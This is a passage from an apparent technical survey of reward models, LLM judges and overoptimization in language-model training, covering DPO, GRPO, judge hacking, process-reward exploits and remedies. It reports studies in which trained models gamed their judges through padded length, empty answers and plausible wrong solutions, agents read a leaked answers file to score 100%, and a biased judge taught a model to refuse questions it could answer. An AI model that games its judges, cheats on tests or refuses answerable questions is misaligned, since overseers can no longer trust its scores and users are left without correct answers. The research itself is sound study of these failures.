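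The penalty keeps the text fluent but does not protect its content. In one of Ziegler and colleagues' runs, a bug reversed the sign of the reward but still left the model pushed towards natural language. The labelers' instructions were to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so while the researchers were asleep, the model learned to write fluent, sexually explicit text whatever the prompt.

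### Training without a separate reward model

The formula for q* also works in reverse. It gives the reward for which a given policy would be optimal, so the policy itself can serve as the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, built a training method, DPO, on this idea. The reward contains the unknown term β ln Z, but the Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, and Z is the same for both answers to a prompt. If people preferred answer y₁ to answer y₂, the loss is

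L = −ln σ(β ln[q(y₁)/q₀(y₁)] − β ln[q(y₂)/q₀(y₂)])

Here σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)), which turns a difference in rewards into a probability.

Suppose β is 0.1. The policy starts as a copy of the reference, so both logarithms are zero and the predicted probability is 0.5. If training doubles the probability of y₁ and halves that of y₂, the difference is 0.1 × ln 4, or 0.14, and the prediction rises only to 0.53. To predict 0.69, as in the backflip example, the ratio of y₁'s probability to y₂'s must grow about 3,000-fold. For a 200-token answer, this is equivalent to raising each token's probability by about 4%.

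*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the older procedure uses comparisons to train a reward model, which is then used to train both the policy and the value function. Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs only the policy and a frozen reference model. It trains the policy on a fixed set of comparisons, like an ordinary classifier. The policy generates no answers during training, so DPO is off-policy. The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities, each measured relative to the reference model. The loss can therefore fall even if both answers become less likely, with the lost probability going to answers that nobody has compared.

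In tests on Reddit summaries, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to the human-written summary about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. In a direct comparison, people chose DPO's summaries over PPO's 58% of the time. On a task with a known reward, DPO earned more reward than PPO at the same distance from the reference model. This held even when PPO trained on the true reward, so DPO's advantage there must have come from better optimisation. These experiments used models with at most 6 billion parameters. For dialogue, the public PPO model that Rafailov and colleagues tested wasn't a strong baseline, since it did no better than Pythia-2.8B, a base model without any feedback training.

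### Replacing the value network with a group average

DPO removes the reward model and the value network together. *Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), removes only the value network. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the group's average score serves as the baseline. The advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

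Suppose the policy answers a maths problem four times and only the first answer is correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group provides no signal.

Williams's proof requires a baseline that doesn't depend on the output just drawn, but here each answer contributes to its own baseline. This does little harm because it only makes the step smaller. With four answers, subtracting the group's mean gives exactly three quarters of the result of subtracting the mean of the other three. Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect because it changes how much each prompt counts. In a group of 16 answers, a single correct one gets an advantage of 3.87, but if eight are correct, each gets 1.

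GRPO's main benefit is that it saves memory and compute by not needing a critic, which the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) notes is typically as large as the policy. However, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers often run GRPO with far more answers per prompt than other methods. GRPO also gives every token in an answer the same advantage, as the 1973 blackjack program did with every decision in a game, so unlike a good critic, it can't identify which step spoiled an answer.

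### Other judges

Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, so developers have looked for other sources of reward. One is *AI feedback*, in which a language model compares answers according to written principles. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from 2022, is the best-known example. In a typical prompt, from *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024), the model is given a conversation, two possible responses and a single principle. It is told to choose the response that fits the principle better, "regardless of how good the answer is from other perspectives", and replies only "A" or "B". These choices can train a reward model in the same way as human ones, but people supply only the principles, and the comparisons depend on how the language model interprets them.

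An *LLM judge* can also score each answer directly, usually with a *rubric* that lists the criteria to apply. Its judgments depend on how the prompt is worded. When Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO, GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries 47% of the time if it was asked only which summary was better, and 54% if it was also asked which was more concise. People chose them 58% of the time. With the simpler prompt, GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, so training against that prompt would probably have encouraged such summaries. Even so, GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other.

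For tasks with a known answer, a program can judge the model's output. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), the reward is 1 if the model's answer is equivalent to the stored one and 0 otherwise. For computer code, a similar checker can run tests. These programs can check every answer the policy writes against ground truth, but they judge only what they check, so a correct result reached through faulty reasoning still earns full reward. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to use tools in solving maths problems, combines a rule-based checker with GRPO and omits the KL penalty. Omitting it is less risky with a reliable checker than with a reward model, because the checker makes fewer errors for the penalty to guard against.

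Developers' reports from 2025 describe using several kinds of judge together. DeepSeek's report on R1 describes rule-based checks for reasoning problems and reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness in general conversation. The Qwen3 report describes rules, a language model that compares answers with a reference answer, and a reward model trained on human preferences. Answer checkers thus seem to have replaced learned judges where answers are easy to verify, while learned judges are still used for other tasks.

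### A discriminator and a critic in one system

Feedback training with PPO uses both of the older kinds of assessor. Its reward model has the same role as a GAN's discriminator, and its value network has the same role as the critic in actor-critic methods.

| | GAN | Actor-critic | Feedback training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What defines success | Discriminator | Reward from the environment | Reward model |
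| What the judge knows | Real examples and the generator's outputs | The critic knows the rewards that followed past actions | Human comparisons of earlier outputs |
| Is it updated while the proposer trains? | Yes | Yes | Reward model usually not; value network yes |
| Does ground truth keep arriving? | Yes, from a fixed collection of real examples | Yes, with every new reward | Only if people compare new outputs |

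The reward model and the discriminator both learn by classification, and their outputs define the proposer's objective. If every comparison set a human-written answer against one from the policy, and people always preferred the human one, the reward model would learn to tell human answers from the policy's, as a discriminator does. But people sometimes prefer the policy's answer, which is why Stiennon and colleagues' model could surpass the human-written summaries, whereas a GAN's generator can at best match its examples.

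The value network has a much more limited role. It predicts the reward model's score from an unfinished answer, just as the critic in ACtuAL predicted the discriminator's score. New scores can correct its predictions, but not the reward model's mistakes. Christiano and colleagues' original loop corrected those mistakes by having people compare clips of the current policy throughout training. Most language-model training dropped this step and kept the reward model fixed for convenience, although researchers have returned to updating it since 2025.

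## How a model overfits to a fixed judge

The frozen judge that overrated "Melbourne" scored the proposer's first answers almost perfectly but its last answers very inaccurately. Selection causes part of this error, because choosing answers with high scores favors those the judge has overrated.

Suppose a model writes 16 answers to a prompt, and their true quality varies with a standard deviation of 1. The judge's score for each answer is its quality plus an independent error, also with a standard deviation of 1. If both are normally distributed, the highest score is on average 2.50 above the mean, but the quality of that answer is on average only 1.25 above it. A perfect judge would pick an answer that is on average 1.77 above the mean. Q-learning overestimates values for the same reason, because it takes the maximum of noisy estimates.

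Selection of this kind wastes effort but doesn't make the answers worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) showed in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that with normally distributed, independent errors, the expected true score keeps rising in proportion to the judge's score. In their experiments the true score rose and then fell, so these errors can't be the whole explanation.

They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the judge's training data. For example, if no answer in that data was longer than 300 words and longer ones were always better, a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit. Training then pushes the policy towards 600 words, where the extra length no longer helps. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the general pattern, in which strong optimization moves a policy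 towards outputs that the judge's training data barely covered, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score.

### The rise and fall of the true score

Tracking the true score throughout training would normally take a huge number of human labels, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model in place of human labelers. This "gold" model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels to serve as proxies. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and used the gold model to measure the true score.

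They optimized in two ways. One was PPO, usually without a KL penalty. The other was *best-of-n* sampling, in which the model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n changes no weights, but the answers it keeps still follow a different distribution from the model's own. If we rank all possible answers by score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, best-of-n multiplies the probability of an answer at rank u by nuⁿ⁻¹. With n = 16, an answer at the very top becomes 16 times as likely, and one in the middle becomes about 2,000 times less likely. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the answers that best-of-n keeps gives the KL divergence from the original model:

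KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Best-of-16 therefore costs about 1.84 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), and best-of-1,000 costs about 5.9.

With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fit the gain in gold score:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

Roughly, α sets how fast the true score improves at first, and β sets how strongly overoptimization lowers it. Gao and colleagues chose these formulas because they fit the data, rather than deriving them from theory. But they settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

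Setting the derivatives to zero gives the peaks.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at the peak | d = α/(2β) | d = exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gain at the peak | α²/(4β) | β exp(α/β − 1) |
| KL at which the gain is gone | 4 times the KL at the peak | 7.4 times the KL at the peak |

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n. The true score peaks at a KL of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. The gain would disappear at a KL of 25, but reaching that would take about 200 billion samples. Reinforcement learning has no such practical limit, because each update starts from the policy the previous one produced.

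Larger reward models were harder to overoptimize. For reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted every reward model size, while β fell smoothly as size increased. If α is 1, even a small drop in β, from 0.40 to 0.35, raises the best gain from 1.8 to 2.2 and doubles the KL at which it occurs.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Making four passes through the same comparisons brought no improvement, but using four times as many comparisons helped substantially. Weak evidence also suggested that reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons are equally robust to optimization, whatever their size.

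Policy size seemed to have little effect on overfitting. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The comparison covered only two sizes, so it is weak evidence about much larger models.

KL divergence isn't a fair way to compare the two optimization methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score. The methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score, and reinforcement learning reached a slightly higher peak. The experiments measured only how far the proxies differed from the gold model's labels. In practice, the labels can also differ from what people want, so real overoptimization may be worse.

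DPO overoptimizes too, although it has no separate reward model to exploit. It trains the policy directly on comparisons, so the policy itself learns any mistaken generalisations from them. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the true score and measured how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers to human ones. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a simple quadratic. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between KL and win rate but didn't eliminate the overoptimization, and may have made it worse. Smaller models were more prone to exaggerate simple features such as length.

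### When a KL penalty isn't enough

When Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty, the gold score still depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. The penalty worked like early stopping, because it made training settle at an earlier point on the same curve. At any given KL distance, it raised the proxy score but not the gold score. Gao and colleagues caution that these results may depend on their training settings.

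A penalty can also fail badly. The best policy gives each answer a probability in proportion to its reference probability times exp(r/β), where r is the judge's score and β is here the strength of the penalty. Suppose β is 0.5 and the reference model gives a bad answer a probability of 0.001. The judge wrongly scores it 5 and scores everything else 1. The bad answer's weight is 0.001 × e¹⁰, or about 22, while the other answers have a combined weight of 0.999 × e², or about 7.4. The bad answer therefore gets about 75% of the probability.

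Doubling β to 1 cuts this to 5%, but it also suppresses good answers that the reference model rarely gives. With β at 0.5, an answer with a reference probability of 0.001 gets more than half the total probability once the judge scores it 3.5 too high. For an answer with a reference probability of one in a million, the error has to reach 6.9, which is only about twice as large for an answer a thousand times rarer. Whether the penalty works depends on how quickly the judge's worst errors grow as answers become rarer.

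*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the scores of the reference model's answers are *heavy-tailed*, some policy can have an arbitrarily high average score while its KL divergence from the reference model is arbitrarily small. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of x.

The policy raises its average score by very occasionally giving answers that the judge vastly overrates. The table shows three ways of adding at least 10 to the average score. The probability of a score above x is 1/x² in the heavy-tailed case and e⁻ˣ in the light-tailed case.

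| Score of the rare answers | How often the policy gives them | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% of the time | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 10.0 |

Gaining the extra reward always takes about 10 nats with a light tail, but with a heavy tail the number of nats needed shrinks towards zero, and so does the change in the policy's ordinary behaviour. A policy in the last row has an excellent average score, but 99.9% of its answers are no better than before.

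Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the true score has no upper limit and the judge's errors are light-tailed and independent of the true score, weakening the penalty lets the best policy's true score rise without limit. To find out which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, although one test, on random strings of tokens, was ambiguous. A search for token sequences that the larger model overrates also found no easy exploit. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would raise the average score by only 0.02 and would require 13 nats of KL divergence.

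However, the condition requires independence as well as light tails, and Kwa and colleagues say that independence seems to fail in practice. A judge with capped scores can still consistently reward the wrong thing. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B to answer legal questions with "yes" or "no". They deliberately rewarded only citations, legal jargon and length, capped each part of the score, and included a small KL penalty (β = 0.02). Accuracy on 320 new questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%.

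The share of the model's responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90% to 11% during training, because the reward favoured responses longer than the 256-token limit allowed and the answer was supposed to come last. Of the roughly 35 responses that contained an answer, 66% were right, compared with 56% before training. It isn't clear whether the model had learned to avoid committing to an answer or had run out of tokens.

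### Answers that convince a language model

LLM judges often score answers without access to the correct one. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained models against such judges on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with known answers. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 2,000 worked solutions. They began with accuracies of 0.33 and 0.61 on 200 held-out problems.

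The policy generated eight solutions to each problem. The frozen judge received the problem with each solution and assessed whether the final answer was correct. The reward was based on how strongly the judge favoured "Yes" over "No". Training used GRPO for 150 to 250 steps, with no KL penalty. The experiments covered 12 pairings of judge and policy, using eight judges from four model families. The table shows some of these pairings, with accuracy measured on each policy's most probable answers.

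| Judge | Policy | Accuracy, start → step 150 | Share of answers accepted, start → step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.5B | 0.33 → 0.02 | 0.62 → 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.33 → 0.09 | 0.68 → 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 0.33 → 0.25 | 0.57 → 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.47 → 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 0.61 → 0.43 | 0.78 → 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.61 → 0.61 | 0.66 → 0.78 |

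Acceptance rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it, but average accuracy rose by no more than 0.04 in any of the 12 pairings. The policies moved towards wrong answers that the judge would have accepted from the start. This differs slightly from the pattern that Gao and colleagues found, because there was no clear initial improvement to lose.

Flat accuracy might only mean that the training was too short or too weak, so Wang repeated it using the correct answers to determine the reward. On 500 held-out problems, the larger policy gained 5.4 percentage points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so its lack of progress under a judge was due to the judge. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, with an interval that included zero. Its failure to improve under a judge proves little, since it didn't detectably improve with perfect feedback either. But its accuracy was 0.32 after that training, so the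 weakest judges do seem to have caused the falls to 0.09 and 0.02.

A developer who monitored only the solutions sampled during training would have missed the problem, because the accuracy of those solutions rose at first in 11 of the 12 pairings. Wang checked four of these 11 pairings and found that the policies had mostly become more consistent. Their random samples were closer to the answers to which they already gave the highest probability, and those answers were hardly more accurate than before. The same thing happened early in training when the reward was for correct answers.

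The mistakes the judges accepted were ordinary. In one problem, three people draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The policy worked out all three numbers correctly but added them to get 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the answer with a score of 0.82. Of 220 answers sampled from those that had fooled a judge, 127 set the problem up wrongly, 54 contained an arithmetic error and 28 misread a quantity. Few relied on anything a simple filter could catch. In most pairings, the wrong answers that fooled the judge were shorter than those that didn't.

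### Judge quality or the gap between the models

Researchers disagree about what determines how much damage overfitting to a fixed judge does. Some think it depends on the gap in ability between the judge and the policy, so the same judge would be safe with a weak policy but unsafe with a strong one. Others think it depends on the judge alone. In a 2026 Google DeepMind experiment on debate, weakening a frozen judge made a policy exploit it faster. This result fits both views, because weakening the judge both makes it worse at judging and reduces its lead over the policy.

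Wang tried to separate the effect of judge quality from that of the gap between judge and policy by comparing pairings in which the two predict different results. Wang measured judge quality by the *AUC*, the probability that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, and measured the gap by comparing the judge's AUC with the policy's accuracy, both on a logarithmic scale.

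| Judge and policy | Judge's AUC | Gap | Steps until half fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, 0.5B policy | 0.844 | 2.40 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 1.5B policy | 0.873 | 1.49 | 90 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, 0.5B policy | 0.740 | 1.76 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, 1.5B policy | 0.808 | 0.99 | 37 |

A judge is "half fooled" when it accepts half of the wrong answers it would have rejected before training. In both comparisons, the judge with the higher AUC took longer to reach that point than the judge with the larger lead. If the size of the lead determined how quickly a judge was fooled, the judge with the larger lead should have taken at least as long.

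Better judges also tended to end up less exploited. Across the 12 pairings, the rank correlation between the AUC and the final level of exploitation was −0.69, with an interval from −0.94 to −0.14. For the gap, it was −0.30, with an interval that included zero, but the difference between the two correlations could be due to chance. Larger judges did better within each model family, but size was a poor proxy for quality across families. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the share of newly accepted wrong answers ranged from 37% for Qwen to 85% for OLMo.

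On this evidence, when the judge is at least as capable as the policy, the judge's quality seems to matter more than the gap between them. Gao and colleagues' finding that two sizes of policy overoptimized equally also suggests this. But supporters of the gap view mainly worry about judges weaker than the policy, and this experiment hardly tests that case. The only judge smaller than its policy was nearly as capable, solving 58.5% of the problems compared with the policy's 61%, and it showed no sign of a gap effect.

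The experiment has other limits. It covers one kind of task, with policies of at most 1.5 billion parameters, judges of at most 8 billion, and two to four runs per pairing. The 12 pairings share judges and policies, so they aren't independent. The judges answered without reasoning first, so a judge that worked through each problem might do better. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Wang chose some analyses after seeing results. He discloses that the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 did all the computation and wrote the manuscript under his direction.

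### Scoring every step

A judge that scores only the finished solution can miss a mistake in the middle. A *process reward model* scores each step, which should make it less likely to reward a fluent but wrong argument. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Under Attack* by training a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on AIME 2024 problems, with a process reward model as the only source of reward.

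With Skywork, a reward model that estimates the chance of eventually reaching the right answer, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4%. With a Qwen model that looks for the first wrong step, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 updates and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which contains no mathematics and therefore no mathematical errors.

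Tiwari and colleagues also measured how much of Skywork's reward came from style. On new problems, the average reward was 0.246 for the untrained policy's solutions and 0.641 for the trained policy's. It fell to 0.472 when another model reworded the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics. The rewording therefore removed 43% of the gain (0.169 of 0.395).

Tests that involved no policy training had given little warning of this. Rewording ordinary solutions had changed the scores of both kinds of reward model by less than 0.1 in most cases. The Qwen model had also resisted a direct search for tokens that raise its score, whereas 100 such tokens raised a small Skywork model's average score for faulty solutions from 0.31 to 0.92. Yet the Qwen model failed more completely once a policy was trained against it. However, Tiwari and colleagues' setup favours exploitation, because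 such a small policy can solve very few AIME problems and so had little chance of earning reward by solving them. They also did no comparison run that rewarded correct answers.

### Blind spots that spread

Besides finding answers that a judge overrates, a policy can pick up the judge's errors and apply them more widely than the judge does. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, found this in 814 training runs with two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. The models answered factual questions or replied "I don't know". They earned 1 for an answer the judge accepted, 0 for one it rejected, and 0.5 for "I don't know". A KL penalty of 0.2 kept the policy near its starting point.

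At its default threshold, the judge accepted so many wrong answers that the models never learned to admit ignorance. The researchers raised the threshold until the judge accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers, but it then rejected many correct answers too. For example, it rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave that answer a 0.96 probability of being correct, and the threshold was above 0.98.

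The 750 training questions included 12 about the capitals of former states that the Llama model answered correctly. The judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, the model replied "I don't know" for 98% of the 187 former-state capitals it had previously named correctly, none of which was in the training data. It still named the capitals of present-day countries. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it named 94% of the refused capitals correctly, so the knowledge was still in the model.

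To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance copied another judge's verdicts and changed only those on the 12 answers. Llama refused 31% of the former-state capitals when all 12 answers were accepted, 85% when four were rejected, and 97% when all 12 were rejected. The trained model refused even most of the capitals that its own judge would have accepted, so training had turned the judge's moderate tendency to reject into near-total refusal.

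By contrast, when a lenient judge rewarded an individual wrong answer, the model memorised it for that question, but only about 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. The dangerous errors are therefore those that follow a pattern the model can recognise from the question. They can also be hard to notice. A model trained with equally strict but random rejections withheld about as many answers it knew, so overall accuracy and the number of refusals were not enough to tell that the other model had stopped answering a whole category of questions.

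### Checking the judge before training

The obvious precaution is to compare the judge's ratings with people's before relying on it, using enough examples that played no part in improving the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes adjusting a judge's prompt until the judge matched expert ratings of 15 software directories 80% of the time. With the same prompt, the judge matched 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54, which implies about 41% on the other 39.

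Fifteen examples were too few even without the tuning. A judge that agrees with people on 12 of 15 randomly chosen items could have a true agreement rate anywhere from about 52% to 96%. Some of the drop may also come from errors in the later labels, because senior engineers rated the 15 directories but a model calibrated on their ratings labelled the rest.

Testing the judge on the untrained model's answers, even a large sample of them, would show only how well it performs at the start of training. Human judges have the same problem. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) reports that feedback training can make answers more convincing to people without making them more correct. High agreement between a judge and human raters is therefore weak protection against overfitting when both can mistake the same fluent answer for a correct one.

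### Remedies for a fixed judge

Early stopping can preserve an improvement only if training produces one first. On Gao and colleagues' curves, stopping at the peak keeps all of the improvement. The peak may also be predictable: policies of two sizes peaked at nearly the same KL, so a developer could perhaps use a small policy to find the KL at which to stop a larger one. In Wang's experiment with the 3-billion-parameter judge and the smaller policy, average accuracy was never higher than at the start, so early stopping could only have limited the damage. Finding the peak always requires some ground truth, because the proxy score keeps rising past it.

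An *ensemble* combines several judges so that one judge's error counts for less. In the example with 16 answers, averaging the scores of four judges with independent errors would raise the quality of the chosen answer from 1.25 to 1.58. If the judges shared half of their error variance, the quality would rise only to 1.39, and adding more judges could not raise it above 1.44. Coste and colleagues proposed ensembles of reward models in 2024 as a remedy for the kind of overoptimization Gao and colleagues measured.

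Judges from different companies can share many errors. In Yue and Vance's experiment, when one of four judges rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three usually rejected it too. A majority vote of five judges rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 crucial training answers, and the two trained models then refused to give 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals they had known. Combining judges that fail in different ways looks more promising. Tiwari and colleagues suggest this for process reward models but didn't test it. One of their models rewarded elaborate nonsense, and the other rewarded saying nothing.

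For questions with short answers, Yue and Vance found that they didn't need an outside judge. They sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained model, then rewarded the model for giving its most common answer, or for replying "I don't know" when the samples disagreed. Models trained this way earned nearly the same true reward on new questions as models trained with the correct answers, and they lost only about 10% of the former-state capitals. The method teaches a model to act on its own uncertainty, but it can't correct a mistake that the model makes consistently.

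The last remedy is to keep some measure of success out of training. This can show when to stop trusting the judge, though it doesn't improve the judge. A second judge is a poor choice for this, because it may accept the same wrong answers. When Wang gave a Llama judge the answers that had fooled Qwen judges, it rejected nearly all the extra mistakes that had fooled the smallest Qwen judge, but accepted up to about a third of those that had fooled the two larger ones.

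Checked answers are better if there are enough of them. Wahi's systems rewrite prompts instead of training weights, but they face the same problem. In one, a model learned to fill its explanations with terms the judge rewarded. Its reasoning score rose from 23% to 80%, but it became no better at finding defects. Wahi therefore sets some test cases aside at the start and gives the optimizer no information about them. In the largest set, performance rose by 11.1 points on the 81 cases used for optimization and by 10.5 on the 19 held back, which suggests a real improvement. Most of the other sets held back only four to eight cases, too few to reveal anything short of a gross failure.

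Wahi also plants test cases that no system could pass without cheating, so a perfect score shows that something has gone wrong. He got the idea by accident, when agents scored 100% on a set of 47 contract cases, one of which had a nonsensical expected answer. The agents had found a file containing the answers. Without access to it, they scored 68%.

A held-out measure has to cover the behaviour that training might damage. The missing capitals showed up in a separate test of former states, but not in overall accuracy on new questions. A model's written reasoning can also serve as a held-out measure if graders never score it. Training then puts no direct pressure on the model to make its reasoning look acceptable, so the reasoning is more likely to show when the model is exploiting its judge.

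## Retraining the judge while the model trains

Early stopping and held-out tests limit the damage from a fixed judge's errors but don't correct the errors. Continuing to train the judge on the proposer's latest outputs can correct the errors that the proposer has begun to exploit.

Suppose a judge again scores Canberra 1, Sydney 0 and Melbourne 1.2 as the capital of Australia. At first only about ten of every 1,000 answers are "Melbourne", so people who compare a small sample may never see it. Once the proposer gives that answer half the time, they will see it often. If someone then prefers "Canberra" to "Melbourne", a single Bradley–Terry update with a step size of 0.5 lowers Melbourne's score to 0.93 and raises Canberra's to 1.27, which puts the right answer first. But the correction depends on where the label comes from. If the judge labelled the pair by its own scores, the same update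 would raise Melbourne to 1.43 and lower Canberra to 0.77.

### Weekly rounds of human comparisons

The oldest way to get such labels is to keep asking people. Christiano and colleagues had found that labels collected only at the start of training weren't enough, and Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic applied that finding to a chatbot in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Roughly once a week, crowdworkers compared answers from the best current model. The researchers added these comparisons to the earlier ones, trained a new reward model on all of them, and used it to train a new policy.

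The researchers ran the extra rounds partly because the reward model was least reliable on high-scoring answers. These were rare in the early data but made up nearly all of a trained policy's output. When the researchers held the number of comparisons constant, crowdworkers preferred the model whose data included the later rounds.

The drawback is the labor and computation required. About five weeks of this work produced some 22,000 comparisons, and each round required training a new reward model and a new policy. The reward model also stays frozen between rounds, so the policy can learn to exploit the reward model's errors before the next update.

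### A discriminator instead of raters

Developers can retrain a discriminator after every update because nobody has to label its data. Each label just records whether an answer came from the proposer or from the reference collection. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, used this to distil a teacher that is available only through a paid service. Such a service returns text but no token probabilities, so the teacher can't grade the student's own answers in the usual way. Their method, *generative adversarial distillation* (GAD), comes from Microsoft Research and treats the student as a GAN's generator:

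1. Collect one teacher answer to each of 200,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations.
2. Warm up both models for one pass through the data. The student trains on the teacher's answers in the ordinary way, and the discriminator learns to score those answers above the student's.
3. Have the student write eight answers to each prompt. Use the discriminator's scores as rewards, and update the student with GRPO.
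4. Pair each of the eight answers with the teacher's answer to the same prompt, and update the discriminator on these pairs. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for two more passes.

The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an extra output that gives a whole answer a single score, D. Its loss for each pair is

L = −ln σ(D(teacher's answer) − D(student's answer))

This is the usual reward-model loss, with the teacher's answer always treated as the preferred one. Each update uses 256 prompts and gives the discriminator 2,048 comparisons, so eleven updates supply about as many comparisons as Bai's crowdworkers did in five weeks.

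The teacher was GPT-5-Chat, and the baseline was sequence-level distillation, which trains the student on the teacher's answers. The table gives scores on 500 held-out prompts from the same source. The teacher scored 51.7.

| Student | Before distillation | Sequence-level distillation | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
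| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 |

On three other sets of questions, GAD still improved the student, while sequence-level distillation often did not. On one set, for example, the 14-billion-parameter student's score fell from 49.1 to 48.2 with sequence-level distillation and rose to 50.4 with GAD. The student trained with sequence-level distillation shared more short phrases with the teacher than the GAD student did, but its answers scored lower, apparently because it had learned more of the teacher's wording and less of what made the answers good.

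These scores are an imperfect measure because they depend on GPT-4o, which wrote a reference answer to each question and rated the student's answer against it. Ye and colleagues also used GPT-4o's scores to choose which saved version of each method to report, taking the highest-scoring one among those whose answers had an acceptable length. The largest GAD student averaged 439 tokens per answer, compared with 329 for the teacher and 322 for the same student before training. Language models used as judges often favour longer answers, which may help explain how a student trained to imitate its teacher could outscore it. People also preferred GAD's answers in more than half of the pairs in almost every comparison, with losses below 30%. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain because human raters can favour length too.

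GAD also needs the two models to stay balanced, as image GANs do. The 7-billion-parameter student scored 50.8 when both models were warmed up, 49.7 without its own warm-up, and 49.0 without the discriminator's, which is slightly worse than sequence-level distillation. Pairing a 3-billion-parameter student with a 7-billion-parameter discriminator lowered the student's score from 48.9 to 47.8.

### The same discriminator, frozen

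Ye and colleagues tested whether the retraining matters by using a frozen discriminator as the reward. They warmed up a student for one pass, then trained the discriminator on that student's answers for two passes before freezing it. After about 300 updates, the student was exploiting the discriminator with answers of up to 1,300 tokens. With a co-trained discriminator, training ran for thousands of updates without runaway growth in answer length.

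Both versions used the same teacher answers, but the co-trained discriminator also compared them with the student's current answers. When the student began writing very long answers, these appeared in the discriminator's next batch beside the teacher's shorter ones, and length stopped earning a higher score. The final students' answers were still moderately too long, which suggests that the correction was incomplete.

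The failure also happens quickly, which is a problem for weekly labelling. The largest GAD run made some 2,400 updates in about 30 hours, so 300 updates take a few hours. A policy could start exploiting a new reward model on the first day and continue until the next round of labelling.

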